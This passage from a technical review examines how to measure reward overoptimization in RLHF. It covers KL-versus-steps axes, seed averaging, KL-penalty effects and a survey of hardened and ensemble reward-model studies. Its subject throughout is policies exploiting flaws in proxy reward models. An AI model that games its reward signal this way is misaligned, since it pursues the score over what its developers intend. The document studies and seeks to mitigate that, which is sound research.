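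The team could instead fit a formula to incomplete sweeps, but choosing the wrong formula can alone cause a large error in the predicted gain. Suppose the team measures gold reward at 4 and 9 nats and fits the best-of-n form, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, to each model. The fit puts the ordinary model's peak at 1.69 and the hardened model's at 1.91, so the predicted gain is 0.22, about half of the true 0.45.

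The logarithmic form would recover both peaks exactly in this example, but only because the numbers were generated from it. Even then, it magnifies errors. If the ordinary model's gold reward at 9 nats were measured 0.02 too high, its fitted peak would rise from 1.79 to 1.86, an increase more than three times the error. The form extrapolated reasonably well for Gao and colleagues, whose reward models differed in size and training data. A team would have to check it again for a reward model hardened in some other way, since hardening could change the shape of the curve as well as its coefficients.

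### Averaging runs that peak at different steps

Reinforcement learning is noisy, so a careful team repeats each run with several random seeds and may plot the mean. If the runs peak at different steps, the mean curve peaks lower than the runs do on average.

Take two runs with gold reward $1 - ((t - t_0)/400)^2$ at step $t$, where $t_0$ is 400 for one and 600 for the other. Both reach a peak of exactly 1. Their mean is

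$$1 - \frac{(t-500)^2 + 100^2}{400^2}$$

which is highest at step 500, where it equals 0.94. At that step one run is already declining and the other is still improving. For any number of runs with this shape, the mean curve's peak falls short by the variance of the peak steps divided by $400^2$. A standard deviation of 100 steps costs 0.06, and one of 200 steps costs 0.25.

Averaging runs at matched steps can produce a false difference between reward models. If the ordinary model's two runs peak at steps 400 and 600 while the hardened model's both peak at 600, the hardened model's mean curve peaks 0.06 higher, although all four runs reach 1. If the ordinary model's runs trace the same curve against KL, averaging at matched KL lines up their peaks, so the mean reaches 1 and the difference disappears. The invariance argument still holds for each run but fails for the mean, because the choice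 of axis changes which checkpoints are averaged together.

Marron and colleagues show the same distortion in chemical measurements of 40 wines. The ethanol in each wine produces a group of sharp peaks, and differences in acidity shift them sideways. The averaged peaks are substantially wider than the individual ones and lower than almost all of them, and each has a step on its downward slope that no single wine shows. *Review of Functional Data Analysis* (2015) calls such an average "inefficient and uninterpretable" when important features occur at different times.

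One standard remedy is to align the runs' curves at a landmark, such as the peak, before averaging. A team that only wants the peak height can simply average each run's highest gold reward. If the gold scores are noisy, this average slightly overestimates the peak, because the highest of several measurements is partly luck.

### When KL does not rise steadily

Step counts and compute always increase during a run, but KL may not. Once KL has leveled off under a strong penalty, estimation noise alone can make a later checkpoint appear to the left of an earlier one on the KL axis.

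The function $h$ is then no longer strictly increasing, and the argument no longer holds. Suppose a run passes 10 nats with a gold reward of 1.5, continues to 14 nats, and later drifts back to 10 nats with a gold reward of 1.1. The run now has two gold rewards at 10 nats. If plotting software averages all checkpoints within a band of KL, it will show 1.3, and a formula fitted to the points will also pass between them. Averaging and fitting could both lower the apparent peak.

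A team can still use the highest measured gold reward, because it doesn't depend on where the checkpoint lies on the KL axis. The team can also connect the points in training order to show any decreases in KL. But it can't treat gold reward as a function of KL, as a matched-KL comparison does.

### The KL-penalty experiment

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. The penalty seems to change how quickly a run moves along the curve of gold reward against KL. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several penalty strengths. A stronger penalty made a run level off earlier on the curve, which they call the frontier between KL and gold reward, but didn't move the curve itself.

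On the made-up curve from the worked example, an unpenalized run that continues to 100 nats ends with a gold reward of 0.79, and a penalized run that settles at 20 nats ends with 1.79. Stopping the unpenalized run at 20 nats would also give 1.79, so a team that looked only at final results could mistakenly credit the penalty with adding a full point.

At a given KL, runs with the penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two scores was larger. Because of this, the experimenters left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning runs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the difference in proxy reward means the penalized runs learned different policies. Two policies can therefore match in both KL and gold reward and still behave differently.

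It is unclear how far to rely on this result, given the paper's own caveat about hyperparameters. The lead author, posting as leogao in an online discussion, said the claim rests only on the observation that the gold curves overlap, and expressed less confidence in it than in the paper's other results. Some other hyperparameter settings had not shown the same behavior, although it had recurred in other environments. One reader asked how large the KL divergence between an early-stopped policy and a penalized one would be, which would have shown whether they had learned similar things, but the data were not at hand.

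In the same discussion, leogao guessed that the higher proxy reward comes from longer training. Runs with a stronger penalty take many more steps to reach a given KL, and the policy may exploit the proxy further during the extra steps. If so, the effect might disappear with a good enough reward model. Matching on KL may also be a limited comparison, since two runs at the same KL may have had very different amounts of training.

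The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. The extra steps agree with leogao's account, but the reduction conflicts with the experiment, where a higher penalty left the gold reward at a given KL unchanged and widened the gap between proxy and gold. The experiment's result seems sensitive to training settings, so the textbook's claim could still be right for other settings.

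The experiment varied the penalty and kept the reward model fixed. It is evidence that a change in training can delay or prevent the decline without improving the gold reward available at any KL. Testing whether a particular hardening method does the same requires complete curves for both reward models.

### Training methods that move the frontier

More recent experiments show that the gold reward at each KL can depend on the training method as well as the reward model, so a shift in the curve need not come from hardening.

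The clearest example comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They studied reference resets, in which the trainer periodically replaces the initial policy in the KL penalty with a copy of the current policy. In theory this should be no different from using a weaker penalty:

1. With an ordinary penalty, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}\,e^{R/\beta}$.
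2. After a reset, that policy becomes the new reference, and the next ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}\,e^{R/\beta}\,e^{R/\beta}$, or $\pi_{\text{init}}\,e^{2R/\beta}$.
3. After $i$ rounds the exponent is $iR/\beta$, which is what a single run with penalty strength $\beta/i$ would give.

If gold reward depended only on how far the policy ends up from the initial policy, weakening the KL penalty would work as well as resetting the reference. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as judge. On a plot of gold reward against KL from the initial policy, the run with resets did better than every fixed penalty strength they tried. It won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.2% for a fixed penalty. Resets didn't help another policy, with 1.5 billion parameters,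 which won 82.0% with them and 82.5% without.

Their explanation is that long training between resets moves the policy into flat regions, where small changes to its weights barely change the proxy reward. They argue that the proxy is more accurate there, and in their runs the proxy's errors on the policy's own responses fell as the policy reached flatter regions. Runs with resets also need many more gradient steps than standard runs, so the two differ in compute as well.

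*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that steers the policy toward the kinds of response on which the reward model can make valid predictions. This method avoided overoptimization even at large KL divergences, while runs with an ordinary KL penalty, at several strengths, overoptimized at smaller ones. The paper distinguishes being near the initial policy from being in the region where the reward model is reliable. A policy can move far from its starting point and stay in that region, or leave it after moving a short distance in another direction.

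Peak gold reward therefore depends on both the reward model and the training method. If a team hardens its reward model and also changes the algorithm or the form of the penalty, a higher peak could come from either change. This problem is separate from the choice of axis, because the peak really is higher and plotting it against a different axis would not reveal the cause.

It also makes the KL-penalty experiment harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues found one frontier for all their penalty strengths, while Ackermann and colleagues found that resets reached points that no fixed strength did. The two results are compatible, since a fixed penalty and a moving one are different interventions. But gold reward depends only on KL in certain training settings at best, so this isn't a safe assumption when comparing reward models.

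### Why equal penalty coefficients do not give equal KL

A common way to compare two reward models is to train a policy against each with the same algorithm, number of steps and penalty coefficient $\beta$, and then compare the final gold rewards. The two policies can end up at very different KLs even when these settings match.

Part of the reason is the scale of the scores, as the earlier discussion of exponential tilting showed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, kept the scale consistent by normalizing the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the initial policy's responses. However, equal variances still don't guarantee equal KL. For the ideal policy, the log-ratio is $R/\beta$ minus a constant, and averaging it gives

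$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]}{\beta} - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{init}}}\!\left[e^{R/\beta}\right]$$

The exponential gives the highest scores a great deal of influence, so the shape of the distribution matters.

Take a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.5$ and two reward models whose scores both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the initial policy. If one model's scores are normally distributed, the ideal policy has a KL of 2.0 nats. If the other model gives half of all responses a score of 1 and the rest a score of −1, the KL is only 0.60 nats. No response scores above 1 under the second model, so moving further from the initial policy would gain little reward. Hardening that removes unusually high scores would make a model's score distribution more like the second one, which would tend to lower the KL at a given coefficient.

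Chance matters as well. Ziegler and colleagues report that models trained with the same coefficient and different random seeds sometimes ended up with quite different KLs, "making them hard to compare". In some experiments they therefore let the coefficient vary so that the KL would approach a target:

1. Measure the current KL and compute its relative error, $(\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}})/\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}$.
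2. Limit this error to between −0.2 and 0.2, so that one extreme measurement can't cause a large correction.
3. Multiply $\beta$ by 1 plus a tenth of the limited error.

With a target of 10 nats and a current KL of 11, the controller raises the coefficient by 1%. Each adjustment is at most 2%, so doubling the coefficient takes at least 35 adjustments. The target was 10 nats when training a model to write positive continuations of stories and 6 nats when training it to write vivid ones.

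This kind of controller fixes unequal KL but not the problem of choosing a single matched point. If hardening has stretched the curve, as in the worked example, comparing two policies at 20 nats will still be misleading. A policy may also not have finished learning when it reaches the target KL. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with an estimate of the best reward possible at each KL. They found a significant gap after 2 million training samples, which largely closed with more training.

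Repeating the runs at several coefficients comes closer to a complete sweep, which traces the whole curve for ideal policies. Differentiating the KL formula with respect to $1/\beta$ gives the variance of the reward under the current policy, divided by $\beta$. This is positive unless all the policy's responses score the same, so weakening the penalty increases the KL, and the invariance argument applies to the sweep. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives KL and true reward as functions of the coefficient for a finite set of possible responses. It also notes that the policy at the limit of optimization is a good indicator of whether overoptimization occurs at all.

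Real sweeps are less orderly because each point comes from a separate training run with its own noise. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient and plotted reward-model score against KL at the end of each run. The score did not rise consistently with KL, which the paper attributes to considerable statistical noise in training. With one run per coefficient, the best point in such a sweep may be best only because of a lucky seed.

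Another option is to tune the coefficient separately for each reward model. In one experiment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) retunes it when the number of passes used to train the reward model changes. In the main experiments, the coefficients for the four language models range from 0.005 to 0.1, a factor of 20, which suggests that a single value transfers poorly between set-ups. The paper also records KL every 50 steps, so readers can check how far the policies moved from the reference policy.

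*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that tuning the KL penalty coefficient was important for performance. It also compared four reward models, using an average over 11 benchmarks instead of a gold score. The averages ranged from 56.9 to 61.1 with best-of-n, but only from 61.6 to 62.8 after PPO. Perhaps the better reward models offer little extra under PPO, or perhaps the runs ended at different places on their curves. One result per reward model isn't enough to separate these explanations.

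The penalty coefficient can affect how reward models rank. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of the policy trained against it. Raising the penalty moderately from zero strengthened the overall rank correlation, but made it less likely that the most accurate reward model would produce the best policy. With a larger penalty, the rank correlation fell too, and at a coefficient of 0.5 training could collapse. Two teams comparing the same ordinary and hardened reward models could therefore pick different winners if each tested at a different coefficient.

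## What published tests of hardened reward models show

Most published tests of hardened reward models find that quality declines later or not at all. There is much less evidence that hardening improves the best reachable policy. Many of the reported gains are in the quality of the final policy, which hardening can improve by raising peak quality or just by avoiding a decline that the ordinary model's policy has already gone through.

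### Ensembles under best-of-n

The earliest large gains came from ensembles, in 2023. Coste and colleagues used five reward models of 44 million parameters each to select among responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as judge. At their largest n, 12,500 (8.4 nats by the standard formula), they reported that the ensemble's gold reward exceeded the average for its five members used singly by up to about 30% when the training labels were clean and about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These percentages measure gains in the final score and don't directly measure any change in the peak.

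With clean labels, probably little of the ensemble's gain comes from avoiding a decline. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe under best-of-n without label noise, so the single models' curves can't have fallen far. Comparing at the same n also means comparing at essentially the same KL, so the 30% gain shows that the ensemble selected better responses at 8.4 nats. The curves may still have been rising there, in which case their peaks could differ by more or less than 30%.

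With noisy labels, the single models did overoptimize, so the 75% includes some avoided decline. Suppose a single model's gold reward peaks at 0.8 and falls to 0.6 by n = 12,500, while the ensemble ends at 1.05. The gain in final score is 75%, but the ensemble is only 31% above the single model's peak. (These numbers are made up.)

A percentage gain also depends on where the gold score's zero is set. Adding 1 to every gold score in this example would reduce the 75% gain to 28% without changing any response. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which avoid this problem because they count how often one method's gold score is higher than another's. The rule that subtracts a penalty when the members disagree had a win rate against single models of 57.2% with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones, so the two gains are almost the same size by this measure. With larger reward models of 1.3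 billion parameters and noisy labels, the win rate was 73.8%.

The baseline in all these comparisons is an average over five single models that behaved quite differently from one another. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others did. The best single model may have come closer to the ensemble than the average did. A developer without gold scores could not have identified that model, so an ensemble that only matched its best member would still be useful.

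### Ensembles under reinforcement learning

Coste and colleagues also trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps and plotted gold reward against KL on a square-root scale. They estimated KL as half the average squared log-ratio. If they applied this biased estimator to whole responses, a true KL of about 16 nats would appear as 150 in the Gaussian example used earlier. They cut off their plots at 150. KL values from these plots are therefore not comparable with those from best-of-n.

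Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules (taking the ensemble's lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement) reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, and they gave better final policies than single models. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, both rules prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, and its policy was then significantly worse. A KL penalty that strong may have kept the policy from reaching its peak quality, so this doesn't show that the single model's best policy was worse than the ensemble's.

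A fairer comparison uses the penalty coefficient that gave each method its best final score. With those coefficients, policies trained with the disagreement penalty beat single-model policies in 60.2% of comparisons when labels were clean and 63.0% when they were noisy. In the noisy case, the best coefficient for the single-model policies was 0.01, too weak to prevent overoptimization. An earlier checkpoint was presumably better than the final one, so the 63.0% overstates the gain over the single-model policies' peak by an unknown amount.

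Policies improved more slowly against the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models than against smaller ones, so Coste and colleagues doubled training from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. The ensembles' advantage over single models was clearer at the higher KL reached late in these runs, and a comparison at step 3,000 would have understated it.

In another test, Coste and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, and the ensembles' gold reward stayed stable. They concluded that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. But the gold reward may have stayed stable only because the KL penalty had stopped the policy from changing.

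Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested an ensemble that needs less compute. Their reward model has one shared network with three small output layers, and it uses the lowest of the three scores. They flipped a quarter of the preference labels and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy against the reward model, while a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model scored the policy's outputs. To test overoptimization thoroughly, they ran PPO for 15 epochs with three seeds per method.

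With a single reward model, gold reward rose to a peak and then fell as KL increased. The shared-network ensemble reduced the decline and reached gold rewards similar to those of three separate reward models. Because the horizontal axis is KL, slower movement along the same curve can't explain the improvement, but a curve stretched along that axis could. Ahmed and colleagues show the gold rewards only in plots, so the text can't be used to estimate how much the peak rose, if it did.

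They also found that an ensemble of separate models prevented overoptimization only if each member had trained on the preference data for at least three epochs, whereas one epoch was enough for the shared network. A test that gives the ensemble more training than the single model therefore can't separate the effect of ensembling from the effect of the extra training.

### What later work found about ensembles

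Later papers were less optimistic. According to Bukharin and colleagues, a group of ensemble papers, including Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* and Ramé and colleagues' *WARM*, slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it. To explain why, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that a policy can still exploit a misleading feature when all members of the ensemble reward it. Ahmed and colleagues report that Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately from scratch. Members that share a pretrained model and a dataset are likely to share many errors.

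Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts gold reward. The correlation was only −0.05 on ordinary responses from the initial policy, but −0.70 on unusual responses chosen for high disagreement. A penalty for disagreement should therefore mostly add noise early in a run, when most responses are ordinary, and become useful once the policy starts producing unusual ones. It would then reduce the decline in gold reward more than it raised the peak.

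A 2026 retest fits this prediction in one of its two settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares an ensemble that penalizes disagreement with a single reward model. It measures how often the final policy's responses beat reference responses written by people, according to a gold model. On a benchmark of general instructions called AlpacaFarm, the results were:

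| Policy | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| After training, single reward model | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| After training, ensemble | 38.3% | 46.9% |

The ensemble beat the single reward model by 11.4 points with the smaller policy and 4.6 with the larger one. In both cases, the policy trained with the ensemble finished with almost the same score it started with, so the ensemble's entire advantage came from avoiding a decline. Leaving the policy untrained would have done about as well. The comparison covers only final policies, so either reward model might have produced a better checkpoint earlier in training.

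On the other task, summarizing Reddit posts, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model with all four policies tested. The smallest policy won 15.7% of comparisons initially, 21.0% after training with the single model, and 6.1% after training with the ensemble. The ensemble had three members, each smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar. Weaker members may partly explain its poor results, although using larger ones did not help the smallest policy. Coste and colleagues had instead made every ensemble member the same size as the single model.

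### A pessimistic reward model with and without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues lowered a reward model's scores for the responses that best-of-n would select, and claimed that a policy could then train against this reward model without a KL penalty. They tested this by training 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts. They used a 32-billion-parameter language model to judge how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones. The initial policy's summaries won 25.6% of the time.

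| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Final KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the pessimistic reward model was better by 33.6 points. This is strong evidence that it resists overoptimization, because its policy moved more than 100 nats from the reference policy and was still much better than at the start. But most of the gap comes from the collapse of the ordinary policy. The best results for the two reward models differ by only 0.6 points, and with 1,000 test posts, the standard error of a single win rate near 40% would be about 1.5 points.

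With a penalty, the ordinary reward model was ahead by 4.2 points, and the two policies ended at fairly similar KLs. The pessimistic model was behind at around 10 nats and far ahead beyond 100. Stretching the gold-reward curve along the KL axis, without changing the height of its peak, would give the same pattern. Other explanations are possible because there are only two end points per reward model, and either model might have reached a higher win rate at a KL between them.

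Xu and colleagues also compared policies directly. The policy trained against the pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty won between 50.1% and 72.0% of comparisons with the initial policy and with policies from several standard methods. It may therefore be somewhat better than the policies' similar win rates against human summaries suggest. Xu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty excludes good policies far from the reference policy. The result at 114 nats supports this argument, but it doesn't show that the distant policies are better than the best ones nearby.

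On a second task, continuing movie reviews with positive sentiment, the gain was larger. The score was the likelihood of positive sentiment according to the model that had labeled the training data, so it was the true objective of the task. The initial policy scored 89.6, PPO with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty reached 91.8, and PPO with the pessimistic model and no penalty reached 98.3. However, the penalty might have stopped PPO with the ordinary model well before its score peaked. Without results at weaker penalties, we can't attribute the 6.5-point difference to the reward model alone.

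The best-of-n results are easier to interpret, because n fixes how strongly the reward model selects. These are win rates against human summaries:

| n | Ordinary | Pessimistic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% | 9.8 |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% | 4.6 |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% | 7.2 |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% | 2.6 |

The pessimistic model selected better summaries at every n. But the ordinary model's win rate was highest at the largest n, where the gap between the two models was also smallest, so the sweep probably ended before the ordinary model reached its peak. The sweep also covers only 1.8 to 3.9 nats. Xu and colleagues changed n during the pessimistic training as well as during selection, so each row tests a different pessimistic model and the column is not a single curve. The results show that the pessimistic model selects better at small n, but not whether the ordinary model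 would catch up at larger n.

### More steps before decline

Bukharin and colleagues make the clearest claim about how long a policy's improvement lasts. They trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, then used three other models to score the results on 128 held-out prompts. Policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models stayed better than the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones.

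A policy that followed the ordinary curve at a third to half the speed would give the same result. Bukharin and colleagues report their results over training, and the text and figure captions include no KL measurement that could rule this out. They normalized every reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the slower decline is unlikely to come from the scores shrinking uniformly. An adversarially trained model might still give fewer very high scores, which could slow the policy even after normalization.

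Their synthetic experiment comes closer to answering the question about the peak. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three random seeds, and they report the highest gold reward during training separately from the final one. They say adversarial training improved the best policy only slightly and mostly made training more robust. Even a slight improvement in the best policy would be more than a change in the pace of training, but the text gives no figure for it, so it is hard to judge whether three seeds are enough to distinguish it from noise.

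The synthetic sweep ran past the ordinary model's peak at step 50, but the decline that followed seems to have been mild. When Bukharin and colleagues continued ordinary training to step 150, the policy often still wrote good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting. On test prompts, only 1.3% of its outputs had both an above-average proxy reward and a gold reward in the bottom 5% of the initial policy's scores, so there was no severe collapse for hardening to prevent over this range.

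The peak may have risen only slightly because adversarial training barely changed how the reward model ranks more typical responses. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. If a policy reaches its peak while most of its responses are still typical, correcting the scores of bizarre responses will mainly affect what happens after the peak.

About 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best final policy, and larger numbers made it worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another. Two rounds of training worked best, and further rounds added little. Because these comparisons use final performance, they don't show whether extra examples lowered the peak or made the decline start earlier.

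Bukharin and colleagues also compared adversarial training with two kinds of ensemble and with a simpler method that adds comparisons against responses to unrelated prompts. In the synthetic experiment, adversarial training did as well as or better than all of them. With real preference data, the simpler method was a strong competitor, but training against the adversarially trained reward model was much more stable. The experiments support the claim that, under one training recipe and at about three times the compute, training stays stable for longer. They give weaker evidence that it reaches a slightly better peak.

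### Better policies at lower KL

A newer study of adversarial training does report KL. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on responses corrupted in several ways and penalized the models whenever a corrupted version scored above the original. They then trained policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters against an ordinary reward model and ones hardened at medium and high strength, with KL penalty coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. They tracked proxy reward and KL per token over training batches.

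Policies trained against the hardened models tended to have lower KL per token over the same batches, and the high-strength model gave the lowest. Tamber and colleagues interpret the lower KL and the better final policies as a sign of reduced reward hacking. But a lower KL at a given coefficient could also come from a reward model that gives fewer extreme scores, even though they normalized each model's rewards.

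Another language model judged the 8-billion-parameter policies by comparing their final responses on 1,774 prompts. A positive score in this table favors the first policy named. The medium and high strengths had the same average scores to two decimal places.

| Comparison | Coefficient 0.01 | Coefficient 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model over initial policy | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Hardened reward model over initial policy | +0.34 | +0.32 |
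| Hardened over ordinary reward model | +0.07 | +0.10 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the hardened models' advantage over the ordinary one is modest. At a coefficient of 0.01, the judge preferred the high-strength hardened model's policy in 46.5% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 42.5%, and the rest were ties.

Better results at lower KL could mean that the hardened model has a better curve. On the made-up curves used earlier, an ordinary policy at 9 nats has a gold reward of 1.68, while a policy at 7 nats on the curve with the higher peak has 1.74. But the same finding could arise if both policies follow one curve and the ordinary one has gone past the peak. On the ordinary curve, gold reward is 1.54 at 50 nats and 0.79 at 100 nats, so the policy at 50 nats is better only because it moved less.

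Tamber and colleagues report no gold-reward curve, so they don't show directly whether the ordinary policy had passed its peak. But they trained with two penalty coefficients, and the ordinary policy did better against the initial policy with the weaker penalty (+0.29) than with the stronger penalty of 0.02 (+0.21). A weaker penalty normally lets KL grow further, so if both results lie on one single-peaked curve, the ordinary policy trained at 0.02 must have stopped before the peak. The hardened model's policy also did better than the ordinary policy at 0.02, and at a lower KL per token. This favors the explanation that the hardened model has a better curve over the explanation that the ordinary policy had already declined.

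The hardened model's lead was also larger under the stronger penalty, where both policies should have moved less. If the lead came mainly from the ordinary policy's decline, it should have been smaller there. The pattern would make sense if the hardened model improves its policy at a lower KL and the ordinary model's policy partly catches up later, in which case the two peaks could still be equal.

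This inference is fairly weak. Tamber and colleagues did not test whether +0.29 and +0.21 differ significantly, and policies trained under different penalties may not lie on one curve. KL per token is also a poor substitute for KL per response if the hardened model's policy writes longer responses. The experiment shows that the hardened models produced preferable final policies at both coefficients, but it does not show the height of either peak.

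The gain also doesn't seem to come from greater accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The high-strength model had a worse loss on held-out preference data than the ordinary model, but it produced better policies, about as good as those from the medium-strength model.

### Exceeding the ordinary model's peak

The strongest evidence for a higher peak comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which modifies the policy update and leaves the reward model unchanged. Its method gives less weight to responses whose advantage (reward relative to the prompt's average) would flip sign if the reward model's final layer changed slightly, and it reverses the update for the least reliable ones.

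With ordinary training, gold reward peaks at a KL of about 100 nats and then declines. According to the paper, this peak is lower than the gold reward at the end of training with the new method. Because the ordinary sweep is complete, a slower run or a stretched curve could not explain the gap. The new method also reached its final gold reward at a much smaller KL.

With the smallest policy, the final win rates against human summaries were 60.0% for the new method and 21.0% for ordinary training. Part of that gap comes from the ordinary policy getting worse during training, so the gap overstates the improvement in the best policy. The new method showed no clear benefit with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the same task, where it reached 66.0% and ordinary training reached 66.9%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

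The paper also measures how often the proxy ranks the policy's own responses correctly. As KL increased, this accuracy dropped toward chance (50%) under ordinary training but stayed around 60% with the new method. The policy apparently improved more with the new method because it stayed among responses that the proxy could still rank better than chance. At a penalty coefficient of 0.001, however, gold reward collapsed under both methods, so the new method does not replace the KL penalty.

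These results come from changing the training algorithm, so they can't be credited to hardening. They do show that training against an ordinary reward model can produce a better policy than the usual algorithm finds. The improvement was largest when the reward model was trained on only 116,000 comparisons, and it shrank as the data grew. This suggests that the modified update has less to correct when the reward model is more accurate.

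### The studies compared

If a study used more than one optimization method, the table lists its tests by method. "Ordinary" means training against a single, unhardened reward model.

| Study | Axis | Did the ordinary sweep pass its peak? | Evidence for a higher peak | Evidence for a change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, ensembles, best-of-n | KL, calculated from n | Yes with noisy labels, unclear with clean ones | Better selection at 8.4 nats, but the 30% and 75% gains are in final score | None reported |
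| Coste and colleagues, ensembles, PPO | KL on a square-root scale | Yes with little or no KL penalty | Final policies win 60–63% of comparisons at tuned penalties | Larger reward models needed more steps, with or without ensembling |
| Ahmed and colleagues, shared-network ensemble | KL | Yes | Less decline, but no stated peak heights | None reported |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ensemble retest | None, final scores only | Yes on AlpacaFarm, where policies ended below their starting quality | None, as ensemble policies ended near or below the better of the initial and ordinary results | Not tested |
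| Xu and colleagues, pessimistic model, best-of-n | n | Probably not | Better selection at n = 16 to 128 | The ordinary model was closest at the largest n |
| Xu and colleagues, pessimistic model, PPO | KL at the end of each run | Yes without a KL penalty | Best summarization results of 40.8% and 40.2%, too close to separate | Worse near 10 nats and much better beyond 100, as with a stretched curve |
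| Bukharin and colleagues, adversarial training | Steps | Yes | A small gain, by their own account | Two to three times as many steps above initial quality, with no stated KL |
| Tamber and colleagues, adversarial training | Training batches, with KL per token | Not shown | A judge preferred the final policies at both penalty coefficients | Lower KL per token over the same batches |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, modified policy update | KL | Yes, near 100 nats | Final gold reward above the ordinary peak, with the same reward model | Not a test of hardening |

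## How to run and report a comparison

Most published tests leave the height of the hardened model's peak uncertain because they lack a measurement such as KL, a complete sweep for the ordinary model, or the best checkpoint's score. Before training, a team can plan to collect all of these. The procedure below compares an ordinary reward model with a hardened one, using the same initial policy and gold score for both.

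### Choosing the axis from the question

| Question | Axis | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Can the hardened model produce a better policy? | Any | Peak gold reward in two complete sweeps |
| Does the policy gain more quality for the same drift? | KL | Gold reward at several KL values |
| Does the hardened model tolerate longer training? | Steps | Steps until gold reward falls by a set amount |
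| Is hardening worth its cost? | Compute, including hardening | Best gold reward within a fixed budget |

To measure how long training can continue before the decline, a team needs to use the same training recipe with both reward models, since a lower learning rate alone can postpone the decline. To compare peak heights, the team should use the recipe that works best for each reward model. Making both comparisons may therefore require two sets of runs.

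It also helps to decide in advance what counts as a decline, how to pick the best checkpoint, and how large a difference in peak height would matter. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, for example, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied whether a policy more easily exploits a reward model from the same pretrained model family. They froze their hypotheses, metrics and decision rules before each experiment and logged every later change.

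Hardening must not use the gold model. If a team uses it to find or label adversarial examples, the hardened model partly learns the gold model's preferences, and a higher gold reward is weaker evidence of improvement. Wang and colleagues had this problem in runs that mixed some gold scores into training, so they judged those runs mainly by win rates from two separate language models. For their other runs, they averaged two gold models from different families, which makes the result depend less on either model's quirks.

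Finally, the team should split its evaluation prompts into a selection set, for tuning and picking checkpoints, and a scoring set, which it uses only for the final numbers.

### Running best-of-n first

Best-of-n comes first because it removes differences of pace and takes little compute. Wang and colleagues drew 256,000 responses from each initial policy (256 for each of 1,000 prompts), fewer than the 307,200 used in just one of their reinforcement learning runs.

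Best-of-n also gives more precise results than reinforcement learning. One estimate, made at 4 nats, was the share of proxy gain unsupported by gold reward when the policy and reward model came from the same family, minus the share when they came from different families. Its 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.008 under best-of-n and from −0.100 to 0.101 under reinforcement learning, which is more than four times as wide.

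The same pool of responses can also predict what a perfectly trained policy would achieve under a KL penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula for this. For one prompt, let $G$ be the gold reward, $R$ the proxy reward and $\beta$ the penalty strength. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of each response by

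$$w = \frac{e^{R/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{init}}}[e^{R/\beta}]}$$

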